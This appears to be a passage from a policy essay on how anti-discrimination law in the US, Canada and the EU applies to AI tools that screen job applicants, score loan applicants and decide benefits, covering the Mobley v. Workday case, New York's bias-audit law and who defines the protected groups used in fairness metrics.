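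Adding points to women's job test scores is almost always illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of job tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disability is different because employers have a duty to accommodate disabled people.

### Lending and benefits in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers consumer and business loans. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule under the Act, taking the position that the Act creates no disparate-impact liability. The rule, which took effect on July 21, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes that for-profit lenders aim at disadvantaged groups. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports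 that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule.

On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge all three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such suit.

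Mondaq advises lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The type of loan now matters a great deal, because a mortgage applicant can use the Fair Housing Act but the plumber who wants to buy a van can't.

States are moving in the other direction. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Justice Department makes the same argument about employers.

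For benefits, the main federal law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. Private claimants have been unable to sue on that basis since 2001.

| Decision | Federal government's position in late 2026 | What people can still use |
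|---|---|---|
| Job application | Disparate impact only as a sign of likely intent | Private suits under Title VII, age claims, state law |
| Van loan | No disparate-impact liability under the credit law | Disparate-treatment claims, some state laws |
| Mortgage | Same position under the credit law | Fair Housing Act, some state laws |
| Federally funded benefits | No disparate impact in the Justice Department's Title VI rules | Claims of intentional discrimination, some state laws |

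### *Mobley v. Workday*

Much of US law on AI hiring tools may depend on Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which makes recruitment software. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software, and all of them rejected him. According to HR Dive, some rejections came almost at once or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

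Workday argued that its customers make the decisions. The court let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software takes part in those decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) then allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim and join it. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a single question, regardless of how much weight each employer gives to the system's recommendations.

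Judge Lin's reasoning also bears on an objection to disparate-impact law. Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that a court can examine a diploma requirement, but a generative model has no separate criterion to isolate or strike down. Judge Lin treated the use of the recommendation system as the practice in question. Title VII also lets a court analyse a whole decision-making process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. An applicant can therefore challenge an assistant without explaining how it works internally, although she still has to show that it caused the disparity.

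That requires data, which the plaintiffs have struggled to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data from its own bias tests secret, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also failed to show that Workday controls its customers' applicant records, and some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put such testing under their lawyers' direction. The advice is sensible for a client but would make published test results rarer. California's regulations instead encourage disclosure, because they treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

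In June Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. She also allowed a claim that the software penalised signs of illness such as medical leave, and dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

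On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't record it. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway and it could miss a real difference in rates.

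The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. A win for the plaintiffs would not automatically apply to developers of general assistants, who are further from the hiring decision than companies that sell screening tools.

### New York City's mandatory count

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, makes employers publish some of these numbers. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark. The employer in the career-break example could publish women's ratio of 0.79 and keep using the tool.

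The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. An assistant could penalize disabled applicants in the way Wang, Shen and Thaler found and go through every annual audit without anyone measuring the penalty.

Few employers seem to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers broke the law or were exempt, because the law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its tool does.

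The city hasn't done much better. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day and describes a December 2025 state audit of the city's enforcement. The city had found one problem among 32 companies. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

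### Canada asks whether a law widens disadvantage

Canada's constitutional test comes closest to MacKinnon's idea, though it has changed since *Andrews*. *Fraser v. Canada* (2020) concerned three retired women from the national police who had shared jobs while their children were young. Colleagues who took unpaid leave could buy back the pension credits they missed, but job-sharers could not. The rule didn't mention sex, and a man who shared a job would have lost the same credits, so a paired test would have shown no difference in treatment.

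The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the women. A claimant must show that a law creates a distinction based on a protected ground, on its face or in its impact, and that the law imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage. The Court found that the women had shown both, since nearly all the job-sharers were women with children. It accepted statistics and evidence about the group's wider situation, and declined to set a numerical threshold. It rejected the argument that the women had simply chosen to share their jobs.

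Two years later, in *R. v. Sharma*, a narrow majority kept the two steps but applied them more strictly. Cheyenne Sharma, an Indigenous woman, challenged limits on sentences that offenders serve outside prison. The majority held that she had not shown that the limits created or contributed to a disproportionate impact on Indigenous offenders, and added that governments have no general duty to remedy social inequality. Someone challenging a benefits system would therefore need to show that the system itself created or contributed to the disproportionate impact, and evidence that a group is badly off and does badly under the system would not be enough.

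The Canadian Charter binds governments, so it would cover a benefits agency but not a private lender, which falls under human rights statutes. The Charter also expressly permits programmes that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. A Canadian agency with that aim could treat claimants differently by group in ways that would be very hard to defend in the United States.

### The European Union

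Under EU equality law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Intent doesn't matter. This standard is much stricter than the one the US Justice Department proposes. It favours choosing the second model in the career-break example, because an employer can hardly call a disparity necessary if it knows of an equally good model with a smaller disparity.

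The Court of Justice has considered stigma as well as material loss. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian company had installed electricity meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court emphasised that this was offensive and stigmatising for the residents, and allowed a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma to complain because she suffered the same treatment.

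EU law permits positive action within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. An assistant that added a fixed bonus to every woman's score would be applying a rule similar to the one in *Kalanke*.

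Under the EU's AI Act, systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or judge eligibility for public benefits are high-risk. A system that only does preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people. In that respect, the exemption is narrower than the exclusion for summaries in Anthropic's terms. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and design the systems for human oversight. Deployers must monitor these systems and tell people when one is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool may also take on the provider's duties.

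Before using such a system, public agencies and lenders that score consumers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. Ordinary private employers don't have to. This assessment is the nearest thing in the Act to a written diagnosis, though it doesn't have to rank the groups. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

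The EU AI Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, if other data wouldn't be enough and they follow strict safeguards. It doesn't give employers a general right to ask every applicant about their ethnicity. An EU developer may therefore find it legally easier to choose a less discriminatory model than to collect the data needed to identify one.

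### Who may name the groups

Where the law permits a metric based on hierarchy, someone still has to name the groups, and a company that does this worldwide takes sides in political disputes. India's official list of Scheduled Castes, for example, includes Hindu, Sikh and Buddhist Dalits but excludes Christian and Muslim ones. Indians have long argued over this exclusion, and a developer has to either accept it by copying the list or contradict the government by extending it.

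Sometimes it isn't clear which group ranks lower. In Malaysia, Malays have long held most political power, while the Chinese minority has been richer on average, and the constitution protects a special position for Malays. An evaluator who looks at income will name a different group from one who looks at political standing. The answer can also depend on which geographic area she considers. English speakers are a minority in Quebec but the majority in Canada as a whole, and the reverse is true of French speakers.

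Developers could let legislators choose the groups by using each country's list of protected groups. Legislators answer to voters, and two evaluators reading the same statute will usually find the same groups. But such lists change slowly. Canada's Employment Equity Act names women, Indigenous peoples, disabled people and visible minorities, and a government task force proposed separate categories for Black workers and LGBTQ workers in 2023. Statutory lists are least trustworthy where the state maintains a hierarchy among groups. Myanmar's government, for example, excludes the Rohingya from the 135 ethnic groups it recognises.

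Asking the public would be a poor way for a company to identify subordinated groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, which showed that consultation on this scale is practical. But in a consultation of that size, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten participants, and some of the other 990 would look down on it.

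Affected groups know more than others about how a refusal or an accusation hurts them, which is why Fredman and Green want them involved. It is hard to decide who speaks for a group and whether decision-makers must follow its advice. Amsterdam continued its welfare experiment for another 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to stop. A developer could give such bodies a limited but binding power, such as the right to have it measure outcomes for a particular group and publish the result.

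Deployers know their own society and often have legal duties there, but they also have an interest in the result. An agency that treats one minority badly could leave that minority out of its list of groups. Figures from deployers with different lists would also be hard to combine.

A developer can include many groups in its metrics without claiming that any of them is subordinated. It could begin with the national list and add the grounds in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which include language and social origin, so that a government couldn't remove a group by not recognising it. Deployers and affected groups could propose additions but not deletions, and the developer would give reasons when it refused one. Only deciding which groups are subordinated, and so which losses deserve priority, would then require a political judgement. People in the country concerned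 should write that judgement under their own names, so that others know whom to challenge.

The law can also limit counting people by group. France's Constitutional Council held in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race. A developer there could still run paired tests on names, which need no data about real applicants.

### Formal metrics need groups too

Even a metric that avoids hierarchy altogether, which supporters of formal equality may prefer for these reasons, needs a list of groups to measure selection-rate gaps. Whoever writes the list decides which gaps can be found. New York's auditors use a symmetric formula but never look at disability. In Myanmar, a formal comparison of the 135 recognised groups would not reveal how a lender treats the Rohingya, because they are not on the list.

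The categories are also open to dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel calls "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary as categories for employer preferences, and auditors who use the same labels for measurement can miss differences within each group. Amsterdam's test relied on a distinction between "Western" and "non-Western" nationalities that the Dutch statistics office stopped using in 2022.

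Formal tests need a baseline as well. Abiri and Towfigh argue that discrimination law compares a practice with what a neutral process would do, while a generative model learns what is normal from text that is mostly English-language and Western. If a model has learned that good interview answers sound confident, applying that standard to everyone favours people who grew up with it. Abiri and Towfigh go too far in claiming that later training doesn't change what the model learned from that text, since alignment greatly changed whom models would hire in Wang, Shen and Thaler's tests.

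Defenders of formal metrics can still fairly argue that these metrics require less, because a developer can use them without stating which group ranks lower. In a country where naming a subordinated group could endanger the group or the developer's local staff, this difference may determine what the developer can publish.
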